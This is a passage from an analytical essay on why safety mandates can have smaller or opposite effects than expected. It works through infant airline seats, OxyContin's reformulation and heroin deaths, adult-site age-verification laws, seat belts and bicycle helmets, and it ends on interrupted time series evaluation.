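The objection about missing evidence is right, but the small number of crashes matters less. Three preventable deaths in 32 years are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 2.7 a decade. Even at the top of this range, the FAA's figures imply that extra road deaths would cancel out the lives saved in the air if about one family in 200 (0.5%) drove instead of flying. That much switching seems very likely if the cost of flying rises by 45%, so the FAA's argument doesn't depend on its assumption that 14.2% would switch.

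The staff also looked at periods when Americans flew less. Airline boardings fell in 1981, in 1991 and after the September 2001 attacks, without a matching surge in road deaths. From 2000 to 2002, annual boardings fell by 56.4 million (8.3%), while deaths of children under five in vehicles fell from 539 to 472 (12.4%).

This comparison is too crude to detect the effect in dispute. If every one of the 56.4 million lost boardings had become a 300-mile drive at the average death rate, about 250 more people would have died on the roads in 2002, when the annual toll was in the tens of thousands. Deaths in cars and light trucks rose by slightly more than 1% between 2000 and 2002, which is roughly consistent with this calculation, although the NTSB staff attributed the increase to the growing number of SUVs. The FAA's 72 deaths over ten years, spread across all ages, would be impossible to see in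 national totals. The fall in deaths among young children is probably due in large part to better use of child seats in cars, as the NTSB staff suggested.

The staff's best argument was that free airline seats for infants would remove families' main reason to drive. Major airlines filled only 73.4% of their seats in 2003, so the staff saw no reason why free or discounted infant seats would cost the airlines many adult fares. Families also already owned suitable child seats, which they often checked as baggage, since the same models were legal in cars and on aircraft. The FAA replied in 2011 that planes were by then 83% full and that most families would have to pay the full fare.

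Some of the disagreement is moral. The NTSB staff compared the exemption for infants to exempting passengers over 80 from wearing seat belts. Bishai (2003), in *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes*, an editorial published with Newman and colleagues' paper, attributed much of the dispute to the "rule of rescue", the preference for saving people we can identify. Investigators can identify an infant who died on a parent's lap in a plane crash, but not which infant in a car crash would have been on a plane if the ticket had been $100 cheaper.

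The United States still does not require infants to use child seats on planes. Kaufman's blog post *Allow Carriers on Planes* (September 2026) cites the rule that lets them fly on laps as still in force. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane with three infants on laps, none of whom was hurt. The NTSB wrote in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) that the FAA had consistently declined to require child seats. An FAA spokesperson told CNN (2025) that the agency was still concerned about families driving instead. CNN also reported that the NTSB had again asked for a mandate, but the NTSB report only repeats requests for a study of parents' decisions and for programmes to encourage voluntary use. The NTSB had closed its last two recommendations for a mandate in 2006 and 2013, after the FAA failed to act on them.

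### OxyContin and heroin

The FAA never imposed the mandate, so nobody has observed whether families would drive instead of flying. Economists did observe substitution after an American drug company changed one of its products.

OxyContin, made by Purdue Pharma, is a prescription painkiller that slowly releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused the drug crushed the pills and snorted or injected the powder to get the whole dose at once, which is more addictive and more likely to kill. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pills and replaced them with a version that turned gummy when crushed. The drug regulator approved this change but did not require it, but it worked like a legal mandate because users could no longer buy the original.

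The safeguard reduced misuse of OxyContin by around 40% in national surveys. But deaths from heroin, an illegal opioid with similar effects, rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014, after changing little for a decade. Some researchers doubted that the new pills were the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Two teams of economists investigated this question in different ways.

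*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares heroin deaths across states with different rates of OxyContin misuse before the drug was reformulated. If the reformulation drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common, and they did, starting the year after. Before the reformulation, heroin deaths had nearly the same level and trend in states with high and low misuse, which makes it less likely that the two groups would have diverged anyway.

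Alpert and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or about three extra deaths for every 1,000 fewer people misusing OxyContin. At that rate, the new pills would account for up to 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The result held when they left out Florida, where police had closed many clinics that prescribed opioids freely, and when they allowed for state prescription-monitoring programmes. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, though it should have if a broader policy against opioids had been responsible.

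In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) fitted separate curves to monthly heroin deaths before and after each possible turning point from 2009 to 2011. The trend changed most clearly in September 2010, the month after Purdue reformulated OxyContin. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August. None of the seven other opioids in federal shipment records showed a significant downturn in the same quarter, so a general crackdown on prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

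They also divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths were above or below the median in 2008 and 2009. Heroin deaths were a proxy for how easy it was to buy heroin. Growth in heroin deaths sped up most in states above the median on both measures, where it was fast enough to double the earlier death rate in about a year and a half.

| | Alpert and colleagues | Evans and colleagues |
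|---|---|---|
| Death records | Annual, by state | Monthly, national and by state |
| Exposure to the change | Survey reports of OxyContin misuse | Oxycodone shipments and earlier heroin deaths |
| Heroin deaths | Up to 80% of the rise from 2010 to 2013 due to the new pills | Trend broke in September 2010 |
| Heroin and other opioid deaths together | No net effect on total overdose deaths | No significant change in trend |

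Each design makes up for a weakness in the other. Monthly data can separate Purdue's change from other events in 2010, which annual data can't do. A turning point in one month could still be a coincidence, but the comparison between states makes this less plausible. Alpert and colleagues' measure of exposure is also more specific than oxycodone shipments, which include pills that patients took as prescribed. However, the two teams used the same national death records, so any errors in how officials recorded the cause of death would affect both.

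They agree that overdose deaths did not clearly fall. Evans and colleagues go further and claim that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pills prevented. Their national test provides weaker evidence than that claim requires. It found no statistically significant change in the combined trend, which is consistent with one-for-one replacement but also with a modest improvement or worsening. Combined deaths grew more slowly after the pills changed in three of their four groups of states. In the fourth, which had high oxycodone use and high heroin deaths, growth may have sped up slightly. The change in growth there differed significantly from the change in the group with high oxycodone use but little heroin.

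In the formula, no net change in deaths means that diversion was close to its break-even level. If heroin was ten times as deadly as misusing OxyContin, only one in ten of the people who stopped misusing OxyContin would have had to move to heroin to cancel the benefit to the whole group. Survey estimates of how many switched vary widely. In one survey of people entering treatment for opioid misuse, about a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and around 70% of those had moved to heroin. But in a national household survey, fewer than 1% of people who had recently used painkillers recreationally had ever used heroin. People in treatment have more serious addictions than most users, while household surveys miss a lot of heroin use, so the true share probably lies in between.

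Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the reformulation stimulated illegal drug markets to grow and evolve over the following years, although the balance might have been expected to improve as fewer people started crushing pills. The formula uses a fixed q, but many new customers can change what sellers offer and how dangerous it is.

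### What decides whether harm rises

Many leavers will accept a close substitute, which makes m large, but the closest substitute is not necessarily the most dangerous. For a family with a baby, driving 300 miles is a reasonable alternative to flying. Driving 1,200 miles is much less attractive and four times as dangerous. In the FAA's calculation, trips under 500 miles account for about half of the diverted trips but a third of the extra deaths. An evaluator who multiplied the average diversion rate by the average distance would miss this difference. Online substitutes can be even closer, since someone who meets an age check on an adult site or a refusal from an AI model can try another site or model in seconds.

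The relative risk of two activities or products is easier to measure than how closely they substitute for each other, but it goes out of date. For child seats on planes, the break-even diversion is the share of families switching from flying to driving at which the added road deaths equal the lives the seats save. It was about 5% at the death rates of the 1980s and 1990s and well under 1% at those of 2011, although the seats were no less effective.

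Whether people switch to a substitute depends on its price and convenience relative to the regulated activity. Purdue did not raise the price of OxyContin, but its new pills were harder to misuse. Heroin had been getting cheaper for decades, falling from more than $3,000 per pure gram in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012 after adjusting for inflation, and some dealers had begun delivering it to the suburbs. The fall in its price after 2010 was far too small to explain the rise in deaths, but low prices and easy delivery made heroin available to people who wanted to replace OxyContin.

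Who pays for a safeguard also affects how many people switch to a riskier alternative. Spreading the cost of infants' aircraft seats across all passengers would reduce the number of people who drive instead only if other passengers are less willing to drive than families are. Infants are about 1% of passengers, so fares would rise by only about 1%, but roughly a hundred times as many people would pay the increase. If they responded to price as strongly as the FAA assumed families would, about as many people in total would switch to cars as if families paid for the seats themselves.

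Putting infants in otherwise empty seats is more promising, because it reduces the cost instead of shifting it. Newman and colleagues report that the FAA modelled this option and found it far better than a mandate. Airlines have little reason to offer these seats if they could sell families a ticket instead. An aviation consultant told CNN that the FAA put airline profits ahead of safety by refusing a mandate. Bishai, however, had argued that airlines would profit from a mandate because they could charge for infants who now fly free.

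Nearly all of the burden of reformulating OxyContin fell on people who crushed the pills, because patients who swallowed them whole got the same pain relief as before. This targeting was less ideal than it sounds, because many of the people who crushed the pills were addicted, and quitting was the response they were least able to make. In the treatment survey, only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether.

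## Evasion and movement to suppliers that do not comply

OxyContin users could not avoid Purdue's change by buying the old pills elsewhere. Most rules on suppliers are easier to avoid because some suppliers ignore them, and users can switch to those suppliers to continue the same activity. If a rule applies in only one state or country, users may also be able to reach their usual supplier by appearing to be somewhere else.

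Evasion is likely to be more common under a rule that applies only to suppliers than under one that binds users directly, such as driver licensing, because users who get round a supplier rule face little risk of a penalty. The effect of a supplier rule also depends on its coverage, which is the share of the activity that takes place at suppliers that apply the safeguard.

The best evidence comes from American laws that require adult websites to check that visitors are 18 or over, for example by asking for government identification. Louisiana's took effect in January 2023, and 24 other states have since passed similar laws. Most apply to sites where at least a third of the content is pornographic. Sites that don't comply risk fines that can reach thousands of dollars a day.

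Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone, including adults, in almost every state with an age-verification law. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, kept operating without age checks. All three have foreign owners, which makes the laws hard to enforce, but Pornhub was better known and had already faced a scandal over videos of child abuse.

### What happened to every 100 hours

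Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured what users did next. They used browsing records from January 2022 to December 2024 for about 555,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to tracking by the research company Comscore. Comscore located each device from its owner's details rather than its internet connection, so the records still included visits through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location from websites.

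Of the 25 states with laws, 15 had them early enough to study. The researchers compared devices in each of these states with devices in states where Pornhub was still available, from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after it. In Louisiana, where Pornhub checked ages instead of blocking access, they counted from the date the law took effect.

In the second month after a block, time on Pornhub was down by 54%, from 1.40 minutes per device per week to 0.64. The averages are low because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. Time on all adult sites fell by only 8% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 11%).

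Brown and colleagues classified the 25 most-used adult sites as compliant or non-compliant to find out where the rest of the time went. Total time on these sites fell by 10%.

| Time on the 25 largest sites | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Already at non-compliant sites | 2.29 | about 50 |
| Continued at compliant sites, which the researchers attribute to evasion | 1.41 | about 30 |
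| Moved from compliant to non-compliant sites | 0.49 | about 10 |
| Ended | 0.49 | about 10 |

The researchers also tracked more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no sign that users had moved to them. Time spent on TikTok and Reddit may have risen, but by less than half the drop in time spent on adult sites.

The estimate of 30 hours of evasion is probably too high. Brown and colleagues could not see whether a device was using a VPN, so they counted all continued time on compliant sites as evasion. Some of those sites admitted adults who proved their age, which is not evasion. The researchers treat this as unimportant because Pornhub accounted for "the vast majority" of time on compliant sites, but its share in their data was only 59% before the blocks, and afterwards more than half of the remaining time was on other compliant sites. They also classified sites partly by visiting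 them in May 2026, so some sites they counted as compliant may not have had checks yet in 2024.

Neither problem affects the estimate that 10 hours ended, which depends only on the total. A shift to private browsing, which Comscore does not record, would make that estimate too high. A large shift seems unlikely, because Brown and colleagues found no increase in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine people choose for privacy. The percentages may also differ for the country as a whole, because 87% of the devices were computers and most people watch pornography on phones.

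### Why a compliant site's figures mislead

Let s be the share of an activity that takes place at compliant suppliers before they apply the rule. Of that activity, a share v continues there through evasion and a share w moves to non-compliant suppliers. The rest ends, so

Fall in total activity = s × (1 − v − w)

For the 25 largest sites, s was 0.51, v was at most 0.59 (its value if all the continuing time was evasion), and w was about 0.21. With these values, the formula gives the 10% fall. Coverage limited the possible fall in total time to 51%, even if nobody had evaded the rule or changed sites.

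An evaluator who looked only at compliant sites would see a 41% fall (1 − v), four times the fall in total time. Pornhub's own visitor records would be even more misleading, because a Texan who uses a VPN appears in them as a visitor from somewhere else. The recorded number of Texan visitors would therefore drop almost to zero after the block.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in states with age-verification laws to an estimate of what those searches would have been without the laws. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same figures.

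Pornhub lost more searches than XVideos gained, even though the first two percentages are similar in size, because people had searched for Pornhub about three times as often as for XVideos. If there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, the changes would leave 147 and 148. The 48 extra searches for XVideos would replace about a third of the 153 lost by Pornhub, and the total would fall by 26%.

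| What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Searches for Pornhub | −51% |
| Searches for Pornhub and XVideos together | −26% |
| Time on Pornhub | −54% |
| Time on compliant sites among the 25 largest | −41% |
| Time on the 25 largest sites | −10% |
| Time on all adult sites | −8% |

The 26% figure is still far above the fall in total time, partly because the two sites have only about 40% of the market. Google also works out location from the internet connection, so people who start using a VPN can disappear from their own state's figures. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured searches rather than visits, and that looking only at the compliant site would overstate the laws' effect.

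The 23.6% rise in searches for VPNs also does not measure how much evasion took place. Someone may search for a VPN once and use it for months, or may already have one. According to a figure cited by Lang and colleagues, 46% of American adults use VPNs.

To calculate the rule's total effect, an evaluator needs data from before and after it took effect on use at compliant suppliers, use at non-compliant suppliers and use through evasion. Without data on non-compliant suppliers, people who switched to them look like people who stopped. People who evade the rule also look like people who stopped if the data record where they appear to be instead of where they live.

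### How much of the market complies

The number of compliant suppliers is a poor guide to coverage. In August 2025, Georgia Tech researchers scanned the million most popular websites for 30 known age-checking services. Their paper, *Papers, Please*, reports finding one on only 13.7% of self-described adult sites in Georgia and 14.8% in Texas, although both states required checks. These are minimum figures because the scan could miss checks that appear only after login. Sites that block a state altogether may also have no check to find.

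Brown and colleagues' figure of 51% is much higher because it measures coverage by time spent, and a few large sites account for much of the viewing. The formula should use coverage by time.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of full coverage. If all 25 sites had complied, and users of the non-compliant ones had responded like users of the compliant ones, about 59% of viewing would have continued through evasion and 20% would have ended. The other 21% is viewing that moved to non-compliant sites, and none of these 25 sites would have remained as an alternative. Total time would have fallen by about 20% if all of those users had turned to evasion and by 41% if they had all stopped. Full coverage would thus have made the law two to four times as effective, but more than half of the viewing would still have continued.

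Total harm could also have risen even though total time fell, if material on non-compliant sites is worse. Before the laws, compliant and non-compliant sites each had about 50 of every 100 hours. Afterwards they had about 30 and 60, because about 10 hours moved to non-compliant sites and 10 ended. Total harm would therefore rise if an hour at a non-compliant site did more than twice as much harm as an hour at a compliant one. Brown and colleagues did not measure harm, so their study cannot establish whether this happened.

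Britain has required age checks since July 2025 and appears to have much better coverage. All ten of the most popular adult sites and most of the top 100 now have them, according to *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*, a summary by Ofcom, the British media regulator. Ofcom has opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services.

BBC News' *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* cites Ofcom data showing that sites with checks receive over three-quarters of the traffic to the top 100. But the top ten account for only a quarter of all visits to adult sites, so three-quarters of visits go to smaller sites. The 77% fall in the headline is another figure from a compliant supplier, in this case Pornhub. Biometric Update's *Is age verification killing porn site traffic?* cites an August 2025 Washington Post investigation, which found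 that 14 of the 90 most visited sites had no checks and that their traffic had risen sharply.

A site's compliance can also change. In May 2026 Pornhub began admitting some British users based on signals from Apple that they might already have passed an age check. Ofcom is now investigating whether this is good enough. An evaluator who classified Pornhub only at the start could miss such a change. Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report* addresses this by using the type of check a site had when a child visited, where this is known.

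### Children and adults

The main weakness of the American evidence is that it mostly describes adults, while the laws are meant to protect minors. Comscore did not track minors' devices, and Google's figures do not separate users by age. The 10 hours of viewing that ended were mostly lawful viewing by adults, which the laws were not meant to reduce.

A small average effect could hide a large effect on minors, even in data that covered everyone. If minors accounted for 5% of viewing time and cut their viewing by half, while adults cut theirs by 8%, total viewing time would fall by only about 10%.

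Brown and colleagues found mixed indirect evidence. Users aged 18 to 24, who are probably the most like teenagers, reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing fell more on computers in households with children than in those without, perhaps because children had been using the family computer. No group in the study reduced its total viewing by more than 15%.

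Supporters of the laws also object to the emphasis on evasion. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* argues that a primary aim is to stop young children from seeing explicit material by accident, and that determined teenagers are a different problem. It also cites the trade association for age-check companies, which points out that most drivers break speed limits but few people think the limits are useless.

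The number of children who see the material is a better measure of the laws than hours of viewing, because a nine-year-old who closes a page after ten seconds adds almost nothing to the total hours. A child who finds a site by accident is unlikely to be using a VPN, but may still land on a site without age checks. In Ofcom's tests, such sites made up 33% of first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing.

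Ofcom also measured what children do on their own devices and found that 8% tried to reach pornography. Half of those children reached only sites with age checks, and the other half, 4% of all the children, visited at least one site without them. Of the visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds and 65% less than 10 seconds.

Ofcom concludes that the checks are an effective deterrent, and the short visits are consistent with this. But a child who arrived by accident might leave just as quickly without a check. An evaluator would have to compare these figures with similar ones from before July 2025 to estimate how many children the checks turned away.

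Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* adds that evasion appears low but that some may go unreported. According to Assodigitale's *Regno Unito, aumentano i controlli sull’età online*, an Italian news report, the children in the device study were aged 8 to 14. That range suits a study of accidental exposure, but it leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are probably the most likely to evade a check.

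## Who remains and how their behaviour changes

Leaving, switching and evading all change how much of each activity takes place. A mandate can also change the risk per mile or per hour among people who continue the activity, apart from what the safeguard does in a crash. Those who continue may be a different mix of people from before, they may behave differently, or they may be in more danger because there are fewer of them.

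### Selection

Suppose 1,000 people cycle in a town. The 800 careful riders suffer 1 injury a year per 100 riders, and the 200 reckless ones suffer 6. That makes 20 injuries a year, or 2 per 100 riders. A new law then leads 100 of them to give up cycling, and the rest ride as before.

| Who gives up | Injuries among the 900 who remain | Injuries per 100 riders | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
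| 100 reckless riders | 14 | 1.56 | −22% |
| 80 careful and 20 reckless riders | 18 | 2.00 | None |
| 100 careful riders | 19 | 2.11 | +6% |

Nobody's own risk has changed, but an evaluator who saw only the average would think that the law had made cycling much safer in the first case and slightly more dangerous in the last.

The effect can be large when a few people cause much of the harm. Levitt and Porter's *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?* (2001) estimated that legally drunk drivers were 13 times as likely as sober ones to cause a fatal crash. If 2% of drivers were drunk, a rule that kept all of them, and only them, off the road would cut drivers' average risk of causing a fatal crash by 19%.

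It is often unclear whether a mandate mainly deters high-risk or low-risk people. Høye thought that helmet laws mainly deter cyclists with a high injury risk, which would lower the average risk among those who still cycle. A Norwegian survey of 1,504 bicycle owners, described in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018), suggests the opposite. Fast cyclists were more likely to wear helmets, so a law might mostly deter slow riders who don't own one. The Norwegian researchers thought such a shift explained the apparent failure of helmet laws better than careless riding did. But helmet wearers in the survey also broke fewer traffic rules, so they were not clearly the more dangerous group.

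The average risk among those who remain will rise if the people most likely to do harm are also the most determined to continue, as may be true of malicious users of AI models. People who leave also take their habits with them. A reckless cyclist who switches to driving may well become a reckless driver, in which case the average risk of driving understates the danger of the switch.

### Peltzman's argument

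Under risk compensation, individuals do change their behaviour. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in 1975, after the American government had required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them.

Peltzman argued that these studies left out how drivers would respond. Driving slowly and attentively takes time and effort, which people accept partly to avoid being hurt. If crashes become less dangerous to drivers, they have less reason to be careful and will take less care. The theory therefore predicts more accidents but fewer deaths per accident among people in cars. It also predicts more deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists, who are exposed to the extra accidents without getting the protection.

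Peltzman reported roughly this pattern. He was most confident in his finding that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, presents his study as a classic case of unintended consequences.

Drivers could respond to a safety device by taking more risks without cancelling its whole benefit. Suppose crashes kill 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people a year, which is close to the American figures for the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose also that a new device cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 20%.

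| Change in accidents | Deaths in vehicles | Deaths outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 35,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| No change | 28,000 | 5,000 | 33,000 |
| 10% more | 30,800 | 5,500 | 36,300 |
| 21% more | 33,900 | 6,100 | 40,000 |

With 10% more accidents, the offset is partial, and the device saves 3,700 lives instead of 7,000. With 21% more, the offset is full, because the lives saved inside vehicles equal the lives lost outside them. Some psychologists have proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in which people have a target level of risk and return to it whatever safety measures they are given. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, describe how critics of helmets have used this idea.

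Few later studies of the car standards found a full offset. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some compensation, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or none. Robertson's *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) studied 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in four years. Cars covered by the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

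Some evidence supports Peltzman. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, used individual accident reports and concluded that both aggressive and inattentive driving are likely to increase as conditions become safer. The Fraser Institute cites a study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race increased. But racing drivers are paid to trade safety for speed, so they probably compensate far more than commuters do.

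In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only how large the response is in particular cases.

### Compulsory seat belts

American seat-belt laws provide a better test because states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, combined records of road deaths from 1983 to 1997 with roadside observations of belt use. They looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt can affect only by changing the driver's behaviour.

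Cohen and Einav found that when laws increased belt use, deaths in cars fell and there was no statistically significant change in deaths outside them. They compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. A simple comparison across places had seemed to support Peltzman, since places with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, but people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous.

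They estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000, depending on the form of the model. The government had predicted 5,536, which is close to what crash research implies. If belts prevent 45% of deaths, this increase should cut deaths in cars by about 14%, or 5,000.

Compensation could explain part of the gap. For belts to save 3,000 lives instead of 5,000, accidents would have to become about 7% more common, which would also kill about 350 more people outside cars. Cohen and Einav's linear model is consistent with this, as its coefficients imply about 400 more such deaths, give or take 800. Their logarithmic model implies about 60 fewer, with a range from 380 fewer to 280 more. Even the top of the linear model's range, 1,200 more deaths, is well below the number of lives saved in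 cars, so the results rule out a full offset but not a partial one.

Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to the government's method, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes rather than drivers seen on the road. Selection could also explain it, since earlier studies had found that careful drivers buckle up first, and belts save fewer lives among people who seldom crash. In that case, raising belt use from 80% to 90% should save more lives than raising it from 20% to 30%, but Cohen and Einav found no sign of this.

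Contrary to their other results, Cohen and Einav found in a logarithmic model of the laws themselves that deaths outside cars rose by about 9% in states that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The increase disappeared in the linear version, and they did not explain it. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found that the increase was no longer statistically significant. They estimated that these stricter laws cut deaths in cars by 5% to 9%, and mostly found no effect on deaths outside cars. But when they gave more weight to populous states, three of their four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after states moved from weaker to stricter enforcement.

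Seat-belt laws save lives on balance, and any resulting increase in risky driving is probably small. Deaths outside cars are an imperfect measure of that increase, because a driver who speeds on an empty country road mainly endangers himself and his passengers. Cohen and Einav also had no data on how much people walked or cycled, so a fall in walking could have hidden an increase in the danger to pedestrians.

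### Helmets and risky cycling

Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether helmet wearers take more risks. Eighteen did not support this idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supporting studies came from the same British laboratory, and neither measured how people ride. In one, drivers passed closer to the researcher when he cycled with a helmet than without one. In the other, people took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon when wearing a helmet than when wearing a baseball cap.

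The count of 18 to 2 makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is, because most of the studies compared different people rather than the same people with and without helmets. In ten of them, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists, for example by drinking less before riding. Selection would produce this difference, since cautious people are more likely to buy helmets. A cautious person could ride a little faster because of her helmet and still be safer than a reckless rider without one.

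Only three studies, all Norwegian, observed the same people with and without a helmet. In the first, 35 cyclists rode 400 metres downhill. Those who normally wore helmets went more slowly without one, while the others rode at about the same speed either way. A second experiment with 27 people had a similar result. In the third, which randomized the order, people who did not normally wear helmets rode no faster with one, even after time to get used to it.

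The Norwegian researchers took the first two results as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reject this, arguing that slowing down when a helmet comes off does not show that people speed up when they put one on. Their objection seems too strict, because regular wearers may have learned to ride faster over several years. But a mandate mainly affects people who do not already wear helmets, and in all three experiments wearing one did not change their speed. They might still ride faster after a year or two of wearing one.

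The review also mentions a report, excluded because it was not peer-reviewed, which found that the proportion of adult cyclists obeying traffic rules rose slightly when New South Wales, Australia, made helmets compulsory. This is the most direct evidence about a law, but observers did not follow individual riders, so the proportion could have risen because rule-breakers gave up cycling.

### Safety in numbers

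A law can also affect cyclists who already wore helmets and do not change how they ride. Jacobsen (2003), in *Safety in numbers*, compared injuries with the amount of walking and cycling in Californian cities, Danish towns and European countries, and over time in Britain and the Netherlands. He fitted the equation

I = a × Eᵇ

where I is the number of injuries, E is the amount of walking or cycling, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b were 1, injuries would rise in proportion to cycling. Jacobsen concluded that b is typically about 0.4. Dividing both sides by E shows that the risk per kilometre is then proportional to E to the power of −0.6.

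If cycling falls by 20%, injuries fall by only 8.5% (0.8^0.4 = 0.915), so the risk per kilometre rises by 14% (0.915 ÷ 0.8 = 1.14). A safeguard would need to prevent about 12.5% of injuries just to return the remaining riders to their original risk. Those who already wore helmets would get no new protection, so their risk would rise by the full 14%.

The size of the effect depends heavily on b, which varied a good deal in Jacobsen's data. The last two columns apply each estimate to a 20% fall in cycling.

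| Cycling data | b | Injuries or deaths | Risk per unit of cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 Californian cities | 0.31 | −7% | +17% |
| 47 Danish towns | 0.44 | −9% | +13% |
| 14 European countries | 0.58 | −12% | +10% |
| Britain, 1984–99 | 1.5 | −28% | −11% |
| Netherlands, 1980–98 | −1.9 | +53% | +91% |

Jacobsen argued that each cyclist's risk falls when there are more cyclists because drivers take more care when they expect to meet them. It seemed unlikely to him that cyclists become more careful as their numbers grow, and he noted that road design and laws change too slowly to explain rapid changes in risk. He also cited a study of 45 junctions in Gothenburg, where collisions rose with the 0.4 power of bicycle traffic after the junctions were rebuilt.

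But a curve of this shape can appear without any change in driving. Suppose two towns each have 100 injuries and 10 million kilometres of cycling, but a survey estimates 12.5 million kilometres in the first and 8 million in the second. The apparent risks are then 8 and 12.5 injuries per million kilometres, so the town that seems to have more cycling also seems safer. Jacobsen's Californian data are vulnerable to this error because he used journeys to work as a proxy for all cycling. He also left out cities with few injuries per head, which may have flattened the relation further.

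Safer conditions may also increase the number of cyclists. Good cycle paths protect cyclists and attract new ones, and Jacobsen notes that the Netherlands adopted policies to do both. A helmet law doesn't change the paths, so if they explain the link between numbers and safety, losing 20% of cyclists would not endanger the rest. Jacobsen's explanation of the British exception raises the same difficulty. He suggested that compulsory seat belts had led motorists to drive faster, which had both endangered cyclists and put people off cycling. In that case, Peltzman's effect on drivers would have reduced the number of cyclists, rather than the number of cyclists affecting how motorists drove.

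The 14% is therefore a plausible figure for a pessimistic calculation, not a reliable forecast.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Researchers cannot distinguish between these mechanisms using average injury rates, but they could using records of the same riders before and after a law. The table shows how each mechanism would change collisions per kilometre if cycling fell.

| | Selection | Risk compensation | Safety in numbers |
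|---|---|---|---|
| All riders on average | Up or down | Up | Up |
| A rider who already wore a helmet | No change | No change | Up |
| A rider who starts wearing one | No change | Up | Up |

A survey that measures participation could also help measure changes in riders' behaviour if it followed the same riders and recorded their collisions, including minor ones. Head injuries are an unsuitable measure because helmets themselves reduce them. Comparing areas where cycling fell by different amounts would help to test safety in numbers, since the risk to people who already wore helmets should rise most where the most people stopped cycling.

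Levitt and Porter's two-car method, which uses crash records alone, can show that a group's average riskiness fell, but not whether dangerous drivers left or the same drivers became more careful.

The main obstacle is the number of riders needed. With 2 injuries a year per 100 riders, a study of 1,000 riders would record about 20 injuries a year, and a 14% increase would add only three. Detecting that increase reliably would take more than 40,000 riders, followed for a year before the law and a year after it. A smaller study could record speed, hard braking and near-collisions instead of injuries, as researchers have done with teenage drivers.

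## Measuring the total effect of a mandate

An evaluator can estimate a mandate's population effect without separating selection, risk compensation and safety in numbers, because the total includes all three. The hard part is estimating how much harm would have occurred without the mandate, which nobody can observe.

### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series uses data only from the place that adopted the rule. The evaluator fits a trend to the data from before the rule, extends it past the start date and compares it with what happened.

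*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005, using 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies. After adjusting for seasonal patterns, the paper estimates that admissions after the ban were about 12% lower than the earlier trend implied, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 16%.

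The usual model is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

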